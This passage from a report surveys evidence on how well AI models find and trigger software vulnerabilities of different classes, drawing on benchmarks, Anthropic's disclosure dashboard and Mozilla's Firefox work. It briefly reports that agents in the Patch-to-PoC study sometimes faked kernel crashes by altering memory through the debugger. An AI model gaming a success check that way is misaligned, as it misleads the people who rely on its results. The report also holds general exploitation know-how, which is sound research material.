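Fuzzing is not generally this weak. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared two tools that Google runs regularly on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Over six months, the model-based BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer Fuzzilli found 37. Only 25% of the bugs overlapped, although separate experiments put the potential overlap at roughly 60%. Either way, each tool found many vulnerabilities that the other missed, and Groß recommends using both.

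One reason for the difference is that a logic bug usually causes no crash for a fuzzer to detect. One programmer's fuzzer missed the bug in the text-searching library that matklad describes because it had no oracle. matklad wrote a fuzzer that compared the library's answers with known right ones, and it found the bug along with a second one. (matklad points out that this is weak evidence, since it is easier to design a fuzzer for a bug that one already knows about.)

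That doesn't explain why fuzzing found only one bug in the informed setting, but the choice of bugs may be part of the reason. Developers have fuzzed SQLite and the compression tools for years, so the bugs that were still there to enter the benchmark are probably ones that random inputs rarely trigger. Fuzzing would probably do better on bugs from programs that nobody had fuzzed before.

### Newer models and remembered bugs

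The researchers also ran blind code review with nine models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, found one bug, and Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, found 15. The table gives these scores and three in between. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for each model's true success rate.

| Model | Bugs found, of 21 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 1–23% |
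| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 11–45% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 11 | 32–72% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13 | 41–79% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 15 | 50–86% |

The rise from 1 to 15 could not be due to chance, although the order of the last three models could be, because their intervals overlap so much. None of the models had the rule or the patched version, so the rise supports the hypothesis that finding logic flaws depends on inferring intent.

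Some of the rise may come from memorisation, since newer models may have been trained on text about more of these bugs. To check this, the researchers asked each model about the bugs without showing it the code. According to Antipov, newer models did recall some of the older bugs. The check can miss memorised bugs, because a model that can't describe a bug when asked may still recognise it in the code.

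Memorization is less likely to explain the gap between the blind and informed settings, since both tested the same model. But the rule could still have helped the model recall a bug report from its training data. Scores on bugs that became public after a model's training would resolve much of this uncertainty, but with only 21 bugs in the set, few would remain for the newest models.

### What a score of 11 out of 21 means

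The intervals in the table understate the true uncertainty because they are calculated as if the 21 bugs were a random sample of logic bugs. Seventeen of them come from SQLite and image-png, so a model whose training covered those two projects well would do well overall.

The projects are also alike in that all four process data according to published rules, such as the PNG standard or the SQL language. Some of these rules are obvious, such as that decompressing a compressed file should give back the original. A model can know such rules without having seen the project before, but it can't know a particular project's permissions that way. The score is therefore consistent with the poor results on access control in the tests by Sun and Meng and by Li, Yu and colleagues.

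A successful input doesn't prove that the model understood the bug, though the researchers assumed that it did. A model that vaguely suspects the handling of very small images could submit hundreds of them and hit a bug by luck. Blind fuzzing's score of zero is some evidence that luck isn't the explanation, because fuzzers rely on luck and try a great many inputs. A better control would be 1,000 varied inputs that a model wrote without looking for a bug. The test can also miss real understanding, because a model may understand a bug but fail to write an input that triggers it.

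The score also doesn't show how reliably the model found each bug. Mythos 5 had 63 runs in blind code review, three for each bug. If it found each of the 11 bugs only once, 17% of its runs succeeded, and if it found them every time, 52% did. Someone who runs the model only once would have a very different chance of finding a bug in each case.

The benchmark also does not measure precision. A model could submit hundreds of useless inputs without lowering its score, but a maintainer who received that many useless reports would soon stop reading them.

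Finally, Anthropic chose the bugs, designed the methods and tested its own models, so it had a reason to prefer a benchmark on which its newest model looked good. But the grading left little room for judgement, because it checked whether an input made the two versions behave differently.

### New bugs from the same study

The models also found bugs that they could not have remembered from training, because nobody knew about them yet. While working on older versions of their target projects, the models found 316 bugs that were not among the benchmark's 21. Of these, 189 were already known or fixed, and Anthropic was reporting the other 127 to developers. The benchmark gave no credit for any of the 316, so it probably understates how many real bugs the models found.

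Anthropic also applied the methods to current software. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that code review found a flaw in macOS and another in Caliptra, an open-source design for the part of a chip that checks firmware before it runs.

The macOS flaw, CVE-2026-43783, was in a Finder helper program that runs with full system privileges. Any local user could have exploited it to take control of the machine. Apple's newer hardware memory protections would not have prevented this, because the flaw did not violate memory safety. Apple fixed the flaw and attributed it to a race condition. The Caliptra flaw, CVE-2026-11835, allowed firmware to change after it was checked but before it was loaded. MITRE also classes this kind of gap between check and use as a race condition (CWE-367). Models can therefore find at least some race conditions by reading code,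 although two cases don't show how many they miss.

Claude used the proof method to find the bugs in the other two targets. One was the verifier for eBPF, a system that lets users run small programs inside the Linux kernel. The verifier is supposed to reject any program that could do harm. Claude found more than a hundred errors in the verifier's logic, including one from 2020, CVE-2026-98041, that let a local user gain higher privileges. Antipov says the kernel's developers have received reports of all these errors and have been releasing fixes.

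The other target was the Rust compiler. Hellerstein gives Rust as an example of a language that prevents memory bugs by rejecting programs that could contain them. Claude found several dozen cases in which the compiler accepted a program it should have rejected. One of these programs reads memory after releasing it. The error that lets it compile had been in the compiler since April 2019 and was still open on December 3, 2026. Anthropic calls the Rust cases bugs rather than security vulnerabilities in the traditional sense, presumably because an attacker can't use one unless somebody has written code that depends on the faulty check.

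The verifier and the compiler suit the proof method because their main rule, that they must not accept an unsafe program, is clear from the start. The model doesn't have to infer the developers' intentions, so the search resembles the informed setting, in which proofs found every bug. Rust also has a tool, Miri, that detects invalid memory accesses, and it confirmed the use-after-free. Even so, Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers, asked developers who knew Rust well to check that bug before he filed it. Other candidates still needed such checks.

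### When a model writes the rules as tests

An earlier study gives a better idea of how often models infer the wrong rule. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had a model propose rules for Python code and then test them automatically. Ordinary tests check single examples, such as whether a function sorts [1, 3, 2] into [1, 2, 3]. A property-based test states a rule for all inputs, such as that no number in the sorted list is larger than the next, and a tool generates many inputs to look for a counterexample.

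Writing good properties takes time and knowledge of the code, so many programmers don't use the method. In this study, Claude Opus 4.1 read a module and its documentation, proposed properties, turned them into tests and ran them. When a test failed, the model considered whether the code or the test was wrong before reporting a bug. Its instructions allowed only properties supported by the code's documentation, its comments or the way other code used it.

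The model also had to check the tests that passed. In one run, it found that a test it had written hid every error. Once it corrected the test, the test failed and exposed a real bug.

The researchers ran the model on 933 modules from 100 packages, 70 of which they picked at random from the 5,000 most downloaded. It produced 984 bug reports for about $5,500. Two of the researchers judged a random sample of 50 reports and found that 56% described real bugs (95% interval 42% to 70%) and 32% were worth reporting to the maintainers.

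The rate for all 984 reports may be lower, because the sample left out the fifth that the model had scored lowest. If none of those were real bugs, the overall rate would be about 45%. The researchers estimate a cost of about $10 per real bug, not including the time people spent checking. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, a later account, mentions about an hour of expert review per bug in the project's second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5 on ten packages.

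Ranking the reports helped a lot. The model scored each report out of 15 against a set of criteria, and 18 of the 21 reports with full marks were real bugs. However, the researchers had developed the criteria after reviewing the first sample, and 21 is a small number of reports.

The two reviewers often disagreed at first. Their agreement score was only 0.31, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Whether an odd result breaks a rule depends on what the developers intended, which outsiders may not know, so any precision figure for logic bugs depends partly on who does the judging.

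The researchers sent five of the bugs to maintainers. One was in NumPy, a widely used library for numerical computing. A function that draws random numbers from a distribution with only positive values sometimes returned negative ones. The model wrote a simple test that checked whether the numbers were positive. Its proposed fix was wrong, so the researchers traced the bug to an unstable calculation and fixed it themselves.

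Another report was about a function that calculates the date of Easter. The model assumed that Easter always falls on a Sunday, but for some years the function returned another day. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can give dates in the older Julian calendar. The model also wrongly assumed that a class in the Requests library should behave like a Python dictionary, because its name and structure suggested it. A maintainer had explained years earlier that it was not meant to. In both cases the test correctly found a violation of a rule that the model had assumed but the developers had not intended.

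Fuzzing with checks from a model, which resembles property-based testing, found only one of the 21 bugs in Anthropic's later benchmark. The targets probably explain much of the difference in results, since many Python packages have had far less testing than SQLite. The Python study also counted any real bug, while the benchmark required a particular one. Most of the bugs in the Python study were not security flaws; one was a missing bracket in the description of a colour.

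Keles, who has worked on property-based testing for six years, describes the same difficulty in *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?* (2026). After filing more than 500 bug reports in a month, Keles wondered how much some of the bugs mattered if billions of people had never run into them. Testers are outsiders who understand a system less well than its maintainers do. A model that infers rules from source code is in much the same position, and may need the maintainers to tell it which rules they care about.

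## Tests in which the model must trigger the bug

Like Anthropic's test on logic bugs, several other benchmarks give credit only if the model triggers the flaw. They cover memory errors, race conditions, and flaws in websites and smart contracts. This rule is stricter than asking whether the code is vulnerable, because a model that calls everything vulnerable, or blames "insufficient input validation" for every flaw, usually has no working input to submit.

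However, a model can fail such a test even if it has found the flaw. Lee, Kim and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries*, measured finding and triggering separately on 20 components of Windows services. Their benchmark centres on races between requests to the same component. The agents had the compiled programs but not the source code. Of 64 vulnerable functions, Codex identified 61 and Claude Code 49, but neither agent produced a crash that a debugger could confirm.

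The researchers' agent, SLYP, had extra tools for examining compiled code and running test programs on a live Windows system. It identified all 64 vulnerable functions and produced confirmed crashes in 67.5% of cases. General agents given the same tools also became competitive at producing crashes. Without them, Codex identified 95% of the vulnerable functions but would have scored zero on a test that counted only crashes.

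### What a CyberGym score covers

Several AI companies report scores on the CyberGym benchmark when they release a model. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built it from 1,507 known vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects. In the main version, the model receives the vulnerable source code and a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words. It must write an input that triggers a sanitizer error in the vulnerable version of the program but not in the fixed one.

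Scores have risen quickly. In 2025 the best model, GPT-5, scored 22% on a sample of 300 tasks. Ding and Wu (2026) report in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* that Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 reached 85.3% on the full set.

Part of that score comes from inputs that triggered the wrong bug. In a task about HarfBuzz, a library for laying out text, GLM-5.3's input triggered a different flaw, but passed because the developers happened to have fixed both flaws between the two versions. When Ding and Wu required the intended bug, the score fell to 78.8%. A language model made many of these judgements, and they still need independent validation. In 22.4% of the tasks, the description, the fix or the program versions did not properly match the recorded crash.

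Even a corrected score would be of little help in comparing classes. CyberGym relies on sanitizers, so it covers almost only memory errors, and Wang and colleagues leave logic flaws and cryptographic weaknesses to future work. Only 141 of the benchmark's 1,507 bugs show up as a use after free or a double free on the heap, the memory that a program requests while it runs, so a model that failed on all 141 could still score 91%.

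The bugs also come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source projects, so a fuzzer had found each of them before any model tried. Wang and colleagues kept only crashes they could reproduce, which probably removed many flaws that depend on rare timing. Later benchmarks share some of these limits. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) also draws on OSS-Fuzz, and all the candidate bugs that *ExploitGym* (2026) drew from CyberGym are memory-safety bugs.

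Triggering a bug is much easier when the model is given a description of it than when the model must discover it. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, triggered the intended bug in about 9% of tasks with the description and in 3.5% without it.

### Kernel bugs with and without a race

*Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence on how the classes differ. It tested an agent on 100 Linux kernel vulnerabilities from a Google programme that rewards people for exploiting the kernel. For each one, the researchers gave the agent the developers' fix and tools for reading the code, running test programs in a virtual machine and debugging. The agent succeeded if it made the unfixed kernel crash.

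GPT-5.1 Codex Max, at its highest reasoning setting, reproduced 56 of the bugs in one run, while GPT-5.1 Codex, at a medium setting, reproduced 47. In four cases an agent used the debugger to alter the kernel's memory or call its functions directly, which caused a fake crash. Pu and colleagues counted these as failures.

Codex Max reproduced 14 of the 16 out-of-bounds bugs (88%) but only 42 of the 82 use-after-free and double-free bugs (51%). Races may explain some of this gap, because 22 of those 82 bugs involved a race, compared with one of the 16 out-of-bounds bugs. The table separates the effects of error type and races, and its last column gives the 95% interval for the stronger model.

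| Type of flaw | Race | GPT-5.1 Codex | GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use after free or double free | Yes | 4 of 22 (18%) | 6 of 22 (27%) | 13–48% |
| Use after free or double free | No | 29 of 60 (48%) | 36 of 60 (60%) | 47–71% |
| Out of bounds | Yes | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 21–100% |
| Out of bounds | No | 13 of 15 (87%) | 13 of 15 (87%) | 62–96% |

Leaving out the races narrows the gap between the two types of memory error from 36 points to 27 for Codex Max, and from 47 to 38 for Codex. Races account for about a quarter of the apparent gap for Codex Max, the stronger model, and about a fifth for Codex.

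The remaining difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Among the bugs without a race, Codex Max had 36 successes and 24 failures on uses after free and double frees (odds of 1.5), and 13 successes and 2 failures on out-of-bounds bugs (odds of 6.5). The ratio of these odds is 0.23, where 1 would mean no difference. Pu and colleagues combined the bugs with and without races and got a ratio of 0.20 for Codex Max (p = 0.023) and 0.13 for Codex (p = 0.002). The size of the difference is much less certain, because Codex Max failed on only two out-of-bounds bugs. Two more failures would have cut its success rate on them from 87% to 73%.

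For use-after-free and double-free bugs, Codex Max succeeded less than half as often when the bug involved a race condition.

All these figures measure how often agents reproduce known bugs, which is easier than discovering new ones. The fix shows the agent which lines to examine, and in most of their messages the developers also acknowledged that someone could trigger the bug. Without the messages, Codex Max's total fell from 56 to 39 and Codex's from 47 to 36, though both agents still had the changed lines. A model looking for unknown flaws in the kernel has more than 30 million lines to search.

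Extra runs helped little after the second. A second run with Codex Max reproduced 52 bugs, and the two runs together reproduced 63. If all the bugs had been equally hard and the runs independent, they would together have reproduced about 79. A third attempt at the remaining bugs added one more, and further attempts added none.

Pu and colleagues examined 13 bugs that no agent had reproduced in any experiment. They blamed eight failures on a wrong or incomplete analysis of the bug's cause, three on the test environment and only two on the difficulty of hitting a short race window. In one of the eight, the agents tried to corrupt one kind of object in the kernel's firewall because the fix mentioned it, but the bug corrupted a related object that the fix did not mention.

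DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest for automated systems that find and repair vulnerabilities, adds little evidence about the Linux kernel. According to Pu and colleagues, only one team solved the kernel challenge in the semi-final, and the final had none.

### Searching for unknown races

To find a new race, a model has to work out which operations might conflict, and a test then has to make them happen in the harmful order. Zhang, Pasareanu and Yang (2026), in *REINS*, divide this work between a model and a scheduler, a program that controls which thread runs next. (A thread is one of several sequences of instructions that a program runs at the same time.)

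The REINS system first runs the program and records which threads use the same data. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the relevant code, guesses which order of events would cause a failure and writes that order as a set of constraints. The scheduler tries to satisfy the constraints and leaves everything else to chance. If nothing fails, REINS reports whether the planned order occurred, so the model can revise either the plan or the guess.

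The researchers tested REINS on 1,500 bugs that earlier researchers had planted in variants of 15 programs. With five hours per variant, REINS found 769. The best tool without a language model, SURW, found 731, and random scheduling found 439.

REINS's lead over SURW depends on a few programs. Without the two where it most outperformed SURW, REINS would have found 634 bugs and SURW 645. Each tool also ran only once. The result is better evidence that a model can match a good specialised tool than that it can beat one.

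The researchers also tested simpler versions on one of those two programs, the video encoder x264. The table gives the number of bugs found out of 100.

| Method on x264 | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| REINS | 68 |
| REINS without reading or analysing the code first | 56 |
| General agent with the same model and scheduler | 46 |
| SURW | 45 |
| REINS without observations from running the program | 41 |
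| Random scheduling | 30 |

Without a record of what the threads did, the model often planned around events that could not occur with the given input. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes a similar problem in a system of about 406,000 lines. The agent could read all the code, but the order of events was recorded only in the state of the running system. Its wrong guesses were consistent with the evidence it had. The same paper cites Jain and Purandare's finding that leading models reliably detect races in small programs, where the model can see all the relevant code at once. Models may therefore recognise races fairly well but still miss them in large systems because they lack the runtime information they need.

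REINS missed some bugs that appear only when a variable reaches a rare value after many switches between threads. The model correctly identified the conditions these bugs required, but the scheduler could not produce them. Other planted bugs needed input data that none of the tools received, which is one reason even the best tool found only about half of the planted bugs.

Planted bugs may also differ from those programmers make by accident. REINS found six previously unknown concurrency bugs in two Mozilla projects, including three in Firefox's JavaScript engine, but nobody knows how many it missed in those projects.

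REINS detects only crashes, hangs and failed checks that the programmer wrote into the code, so it would miss a silent error like the one in MITRE's bank example. The results therefore cover the races that are easiest to confirm.

Models can also help by directing a fuzzer to particular parts of the code. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) reports about 200 distinct Linux kernel crashes found with help from models. One was a double free that occurs only when two threads run very different parts of the networking code at the same time. A model had linked the two parts, and the fuzzer then focused on them. According to *Breaking the Coupling* (2026), earlier kernel fuzzers that used language models did not deliberately target interactions between concurrent inputs, so they may have found few races for that reason alone.

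A proof can confirm a race condition without reproducing the timing that triggers it. In tests of *Mizzle*, models tried to prove that small programs contained race conditions and other concurrency bugs. The researchers also found two previously unknown bugs, but they say their experiment does not measure how well models find bugs.

### Business logic and races in hacking exercises

*Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller test, in which agents attempted 30 exercises that each required breaking into a small website and retrieving a secret text. The exercises covered 14 types of vulnerability and had no public solutions. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5, solved 19. The researchers' own agents, running GPT-5, also solved 19 at least once in three attempts.

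The simplest of these agents solved only 12 exercises on every one of its three attempts. Adding one model to make a plan and another to criticise each step made the agent more reliable, raising that number to 16, but the number of exercises it solved at least once stayed at 19.

The agents tended to fail on the same types of exercise, for different reasons. The table gives the causes that the researchers identified.

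| Type of exercise | Exercises | Cause of failure | Tools or reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 3 | The agents had no browser in which to run the script | Tools |
| Business logic | 3 | The agents looked for standard technical flaws and did not work out how the site should behave | Reasoning |
| Blind SQL injection | 1 | The agents lost track during a long series of dependent steps | Reasoning |
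| Race | 1 | The researchers' agents could take only one action at a time; Claude Code did not infer that it needed parallel actions | Tools for the first, reasoning for the second |

In their conclusions, Bouchari and colleagues list concurrency among the tools their agents lacked, but this explains only their own agents' failure, since Claude Code could have started several agents in parallel and didn't.

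The failures on business logic are consistent with the weak results on access control in the tests on labelled code, since both kinds of flaw often break rules specific to one program. Three failures out of three are still compatible with a true success rate of up to 56%, and a single race-condition exercise is almost no evidence about race conditions in general.

The agents could find some missing permission checks. In one exercise, a shop let any visitor open any customer's receipt, and an agent found the flaw and used it to retrieve the secret. However, nearly every shop has the rule that customers may see only their own receipts, so this result doesn't show that agents can find violations of rules specific to one shop.

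The planning model identified the right vulnerability in 23 of the 30 exercises, and the agents solved 19 of those. Bouchari and colleagues conclude that recognising the flaw is the main obstacle. Lee and colleagues found nearly the opposite on Windows, where Codex recognised almost every flaw but triggered none. The different targets probably explain much of this contrast. A website answers each request, so an agent can learn from failed attempts with very simple tools. The Windows flaws required special debugging tools and often precise timing.

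### Stolen money as an oracle

Smart contracts provide a test of the oracle argument because a program can measure the loss from a theft. If the argument is right, agents should do well when they can see whether an attack makes money.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CyberChainBench*, collected 541 real thefts and recreated the state of the blockchain at the time of each one. In the detection task, the agent had to name the vulnerable function and choose the type of flaw from five options, with no way to test its answer. In the exploitation task, which used 200 of the thefts, the researchers told the agent the function and the type of flaw, and let it try attacks on a private copy of the blockchain and see the profit.

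The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, scored 37.5% on detection and 43.7% on exploitation. The exploitation score measures how much of the original thief's profit the agent took, not the share of attacks that worked, so an agent that took half as much got half the credit. On average, the best agent took less than half of the original profit, even when given the bug's type and location and an exact measure of success.

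One reason may be that profit gives the agent little guidance during the search. Huang and colleagues found that profit typically stayed at zero over many attempts, then jumped close to its maximum once the agent understood the central step. The oracle could confirm a finished attack but could not show whether the agent was getting closer to one. An automatic check also did little for fuzzing in Anthropic's study of logic bugs.

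Information seems to have helped more than the oracle. EVMbench, an earlier benchmark by OpenAI and two other companies, contains 120 flaws from public auditing contests. In its original tests, the best agents detected 45.6% of the flaws and exploited 72.2% of a selected subset. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) reports that hints from people raised one agent's exploitation score from 65.2% to 95.7%. The benchmark measured stolen funds both with and without the hints, so the oracle can't account for that improvement.

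Peng and colleagues also tested agents on 22 thefts that happened after the models' release. The best agent detected 65% of the flaws, but all 110 attempts to exploit them failed. These agents had no hints and had to work out how to obtain the funds for the attack. In CyberChainBench, where agents were told each flaw's type and location, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 38.8% on exploiting the flaws behind thefts from 2025 onwards. The set-up and the older models therefore explain much of the failure in Peng's test, but the result shows that a measurable loss isn't enough on its own for agents to succeed at exploitation.

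None of these tests isolates the effect of the oracle. That would require the same agent to attack the same contracts, given the same hints, both with and without the profit figure. The results so far suggest that an oracle helps less than the argument implies.

Agents also recognised some flaws better than others, although a loss of money can reveal all of them. In CyberChainBench, they were best at recognising reentrancy, in which a contract sends money before updating its records, so the recipient can call it again and be paid twice. They often mistook errors in a contract's own accounting for price manipulation, in which an attacker distorts a price that the contract relies on. Peng and colleagues found that agents reliably caught well-known patterns, including missing access controls.

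That last result seems to conflict with the poor scores on access control in Python and C, but many contracts share the same basic rules about who may do what. For example, the SafeMoon contract lost $8.6 million because it let anyone destroy other people's tokens.

Models probably recognise some flaws because their training data included reports of them. Claude Opus 4.7's detection score was 36.3% for thefts before 2025 and 20.9% for later ones, which happened after its training data ended. Its exploitation score fell by only six points. An article about a theft often names the vulnerable function, which is enough to answer the detection question, but exploitation still requires writing a working attack.

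## Public records of vulnerabilities found with AI

Most of the tests described so far used known flaws. Companies and software projects also publish records of new flaws that models have found in real software. A model can't have memorised these, so the records are good evidence that a model can find flaws of a given class, although they can't be used to measure recall. Several steps also come between finding a flaw and publishing it, and each can change the mix of classes in the records.

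### From candidate to public record

Anthropic keeps a public dashboard of the flaws Claude models have found in open-source software. The table gives the totals Anthropic (2026) published on 2 November, with definitions partly from its *About this dashboard* (2026).

| Stage | Findings | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability, before any check |
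| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that outside security firms have examined |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Real bugs in the firms' judgement, including duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 1,862 after a firm's review and 3,225 without one |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports that maintainers have answered |
| Patched | 629 | Fixes that appeared after the report |

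The 5,087 reported findings include some that are not among the 6,009 confirmed ones, because nearly two-thirds of the reports went to maintainers without an independent check. Some of those may be false. Many confirmed bugs are still unreported because Anthropic and the firms lack the capacity to report them.

On the slower route, one of six firms reproduces the flaw, judges its severity and writes a report for the maintainers. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announced a faster route, OSS Scanner. Projects that sign up receive the model's reports without human review.

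Anthropic also records findings in a public ledger. At first, an entry shows only a date and a hash, a short code calculated from the details of the finding. Anyone can later use the hash to check that Anthropic has not changed them. Once the maintainers have the report, the entry also shows its status and severity. It names the project and the class of bug only when the disclosure window closes. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the window normally closes after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets shorter periods for flaws reported from January 2027.

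Maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory, and some fix a flaw without one. By 2 November the findings had received 230 CVEs, but the dashboard listed only 95. The other 135 belonged to findings whose disclosure window was still open or whose CVE record was not yet public.

### Counting the listed CVEs by class

When Anthropic (2026) introduced the dashboard in May, it said the dashboard included a breakdown by class, but the November version does not mention one. The counts in this table are this report's own, based on the label Anthropic gives each listed CVE. Four findings have two CVEs each, so the 95 CVEs describe 91 findings.

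| Label | CVEs | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds write | 45 | 42 |
| Use after free (including double free) | 15 | 14 |
| Out-of-bounds read | 5 | 5 |
| Integer error | 2 | 2 |
| Faulty check of a certificate, signature or similar proof | 7 | 7 |
| Injection of queries, commands, code or scripts | 6 | 6 |
| Login bypass or broken authorisation | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe file path or link | 3 | 3 |
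| Weak cryptography | 2 | 2 |
| Exhaustion of processor time or memory | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 3 | 3 |
| Race | 0 | 0 |
| Side channel | 0 | 0 |

Out-of-bounds and use-after-free errors account for 65 of the 95 CVEs (68%). One of the three CVEs in the "other" row also appears to be a memory error, since its title describes a buffer overflow in LibreOffice.

The list also includes many other kinds of flaw. Several are in cryptographic libraries, including one that let an attacker forge certificates. Five are login or authorisation flaws, although models did badly on access control in the tests on labelled code. One of the five gave outsiders administrator rights in the chat program Rocket.Chat, and another let a key for one Gitea code repository read data from other repositories. So models can find some access-control flaws, but the list doesn't show how many they miss.

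It is also unclear whether the model was the first to find one of the five, a flaw in the workflow system Temporal. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* cites it as an example of a flaw whose patch seems to have come out before Anthropic reported it.

The mix of classes depends heavily on which projects Anthropic scanned. Fifteen of the CVEs are in programs written mainly in languages that manage memory automatically, such as PHP, Go and JavaScript, and none of these is a memory error. The other 80 are in programs written mainly in C, C++ or Rust, and 65 of them (81%) are labeled as memory errors. If Anthropic had scanned more web applications, the share of memory errors would probably be lower, even with the same model.

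Four projects also account for almost half of the CVEs on the list, with 13 in wolfSSL, 12 each in FreeRDP and LibreOffice, and 7 in Wireshark. An earlier list was more concentrated. In April, VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, listed the first 40 CVEs credited to Anthropic, and 37 were in Firefox or wolfSSL.

The labels often record the effect of a flaw rather than its cause. Only two CVEs are labelled "integer error", but seven others labelled as out-of-bounds errors have titles that give an integer overflow, underflow or truncation as the cause. Some race conditions may also be labelled by their effect. One Linux entry, labelled as a use after free, involves a call from another process and memory that the kernel releases during clean-up. Timing may well be part of the cause, but this isn't clear from the label or the title.

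### Why memory errors are more likely to reach the list

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues described a search that favoured memory errors, partly because these are easy to check and the team knew them well. Their main reasons were that critical software is written largely in C and C++, and that people have audited this code so often that finding any remaining bug is a good test of a model.

Later steps probably strengthen this preference, because a firm has to reproduce each flaw and agree that it is a vulnerability. Both are easier when the flaw causes a crash than when it breaks an unwritten rule.

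A modest difference between classes at these steps would produce the observed mix. Suppose a model found equal numbers of memory errors and other flaws, but each memory error was twice as likely to reach the public list. Two-thirds of the list would then be memory errors, close to the actual 68%. A model that found twice as many memory errors as other flaws would produce the same proportions if every flaw had an equal chance of reaching the list. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what share of each class passes each step, which the dashboard doesn't include.

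The listed findings are also less than 2% of those reported to maintainers. The classes of most of the others are not yet public, and their mix could be quite different from the mix listed.

The dashboard's severity ratings show how much this kind of selection can matter. By May, reviewers had confirmed 1,587 findings that the model had rated high or critical, and they agreed that 1,094 of them (69%) were at least high. In November, the dashboard's corresponding figure was 1,373 of 1,430 (96%), but it covered only reviewed findings that had reached the ledger. Anthropic reports severe flaws first, so findings that reviewers downgraded were probably less likely to be included.

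Maintainers were much less likely to agree with the model's severity ratings. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at the findings in the ledger that both had rated. The model rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

### The Firefox bugs

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes 271 security bugs that Mozilla found with the model and fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Anthropic had given only selected organisations access to the model.

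Mozilla does not divide the 271 bugs by class, but it published 12 of its bug reports. It tried to choose reports from a range of browser components and calls the selection somewhat arbitrary, so the 12 are a better guide to the variety of bugs than to how common each class is.

Five of the 12 are use-after-free bugs, and two of these are caused by races. Firefox displays web pages in processes with few privileges, which send messages to a more privileged parent process. In both races, an attacker who already controls a page's process can send messages that make the parent use memory it has freed. For one of them, the model sent thousands of items to make a copying loop run longer, which gave the race more time to occur. A list that recorded only the effects of bugs would include these two as use-after-free bugs without showing that races caused them.

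Two of the other bugs involve mistakes about what to trust. In one, a page's process could choose an image for the parent process to decode. This is harmless by itself, but it would let an attacker reach any flaw in the parent's image decoder. Mozilla says finding this bug required reasoning about how far the parent should trust its inputs, which is hard to automate. The other bug was a gap in the checks on data leaving a sandbox, an isolated area where Firefox runs code from outside libraries.

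One of the bugs, in the code for a common part of web forms, was 15 years old. Another, a use-after-free in code that transforms XML documents, was 20 years old and occurred when a function was called again before its first call had finished.

Mozilla's harness probably favours bugs that cause a visible failure. Mozilla built it on top of its existing fuzzing system, and the model has to write a test that reproduces each suspected bug. This requirement filters out most speculative reports, but also real flaws for which the model can't write a test. Mozilla also bases high severity ratings on predictable crash symptoms, such as a use-after-free reported by AddressSanitizer.

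The harness also made it easier to find races between processes. When looking for ways to escape a page's process, the model could rewrite the Firefox code that runs inside it, as an attacker who had taken over the process could. Mozilla says such bugs are notoriously hard to find by fuzzing, and that AI analysis covers them much more thoroughly.

Mozilla's account also describes some failures, which most records leave out. The logs contained many attempts by the model to escape by altering prototypes, the template objects from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Human researchers had used this method in earlier years, and Mozilla had responded by making prototypes in the parent process unchangeable by default. The model's attempts failed because of this change, so they don't show that it is bad at finding such flaws.

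Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Outsiders reported 41 of them. Besides the 271, Mozilla found another 111 itself, roughly a third of them through fuzzing and other techniques. Older methods therefore still found about 37 bugs that month, perhaps as many as before.

### VulnCheck's criticism

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much more critical of Anthropic's record. VulnCheck counted 442 CVEs attributable to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026, and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. It also notes that the ledger lists just 217 findings as fixed.

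VulnCheck counts 442 CVEs, more than the dashboard's 230, because it also searches CVE records, advisories and Linux kernel changes for credits to Anthropic. But CVEs are a poor unit for comparing output because the number of bugs per CVE varies. Mozilla grouped 316 internally found bugs in Firefox 150 under only three CVEs, one of which covers 154 bugs. That total is higher than the 271 bugs found with Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's dashboard, four findings have two CVEs each.

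Only two of the flaws have been exploited. The rest may be of little use to attackers, as VulnCheck suspects, or maintainers may have fixed them before attackers learned of them. One of the two exploited flaws, CVE-2026-26980, is an injection flaw in the publishing system Ghost that let anyone read its database.

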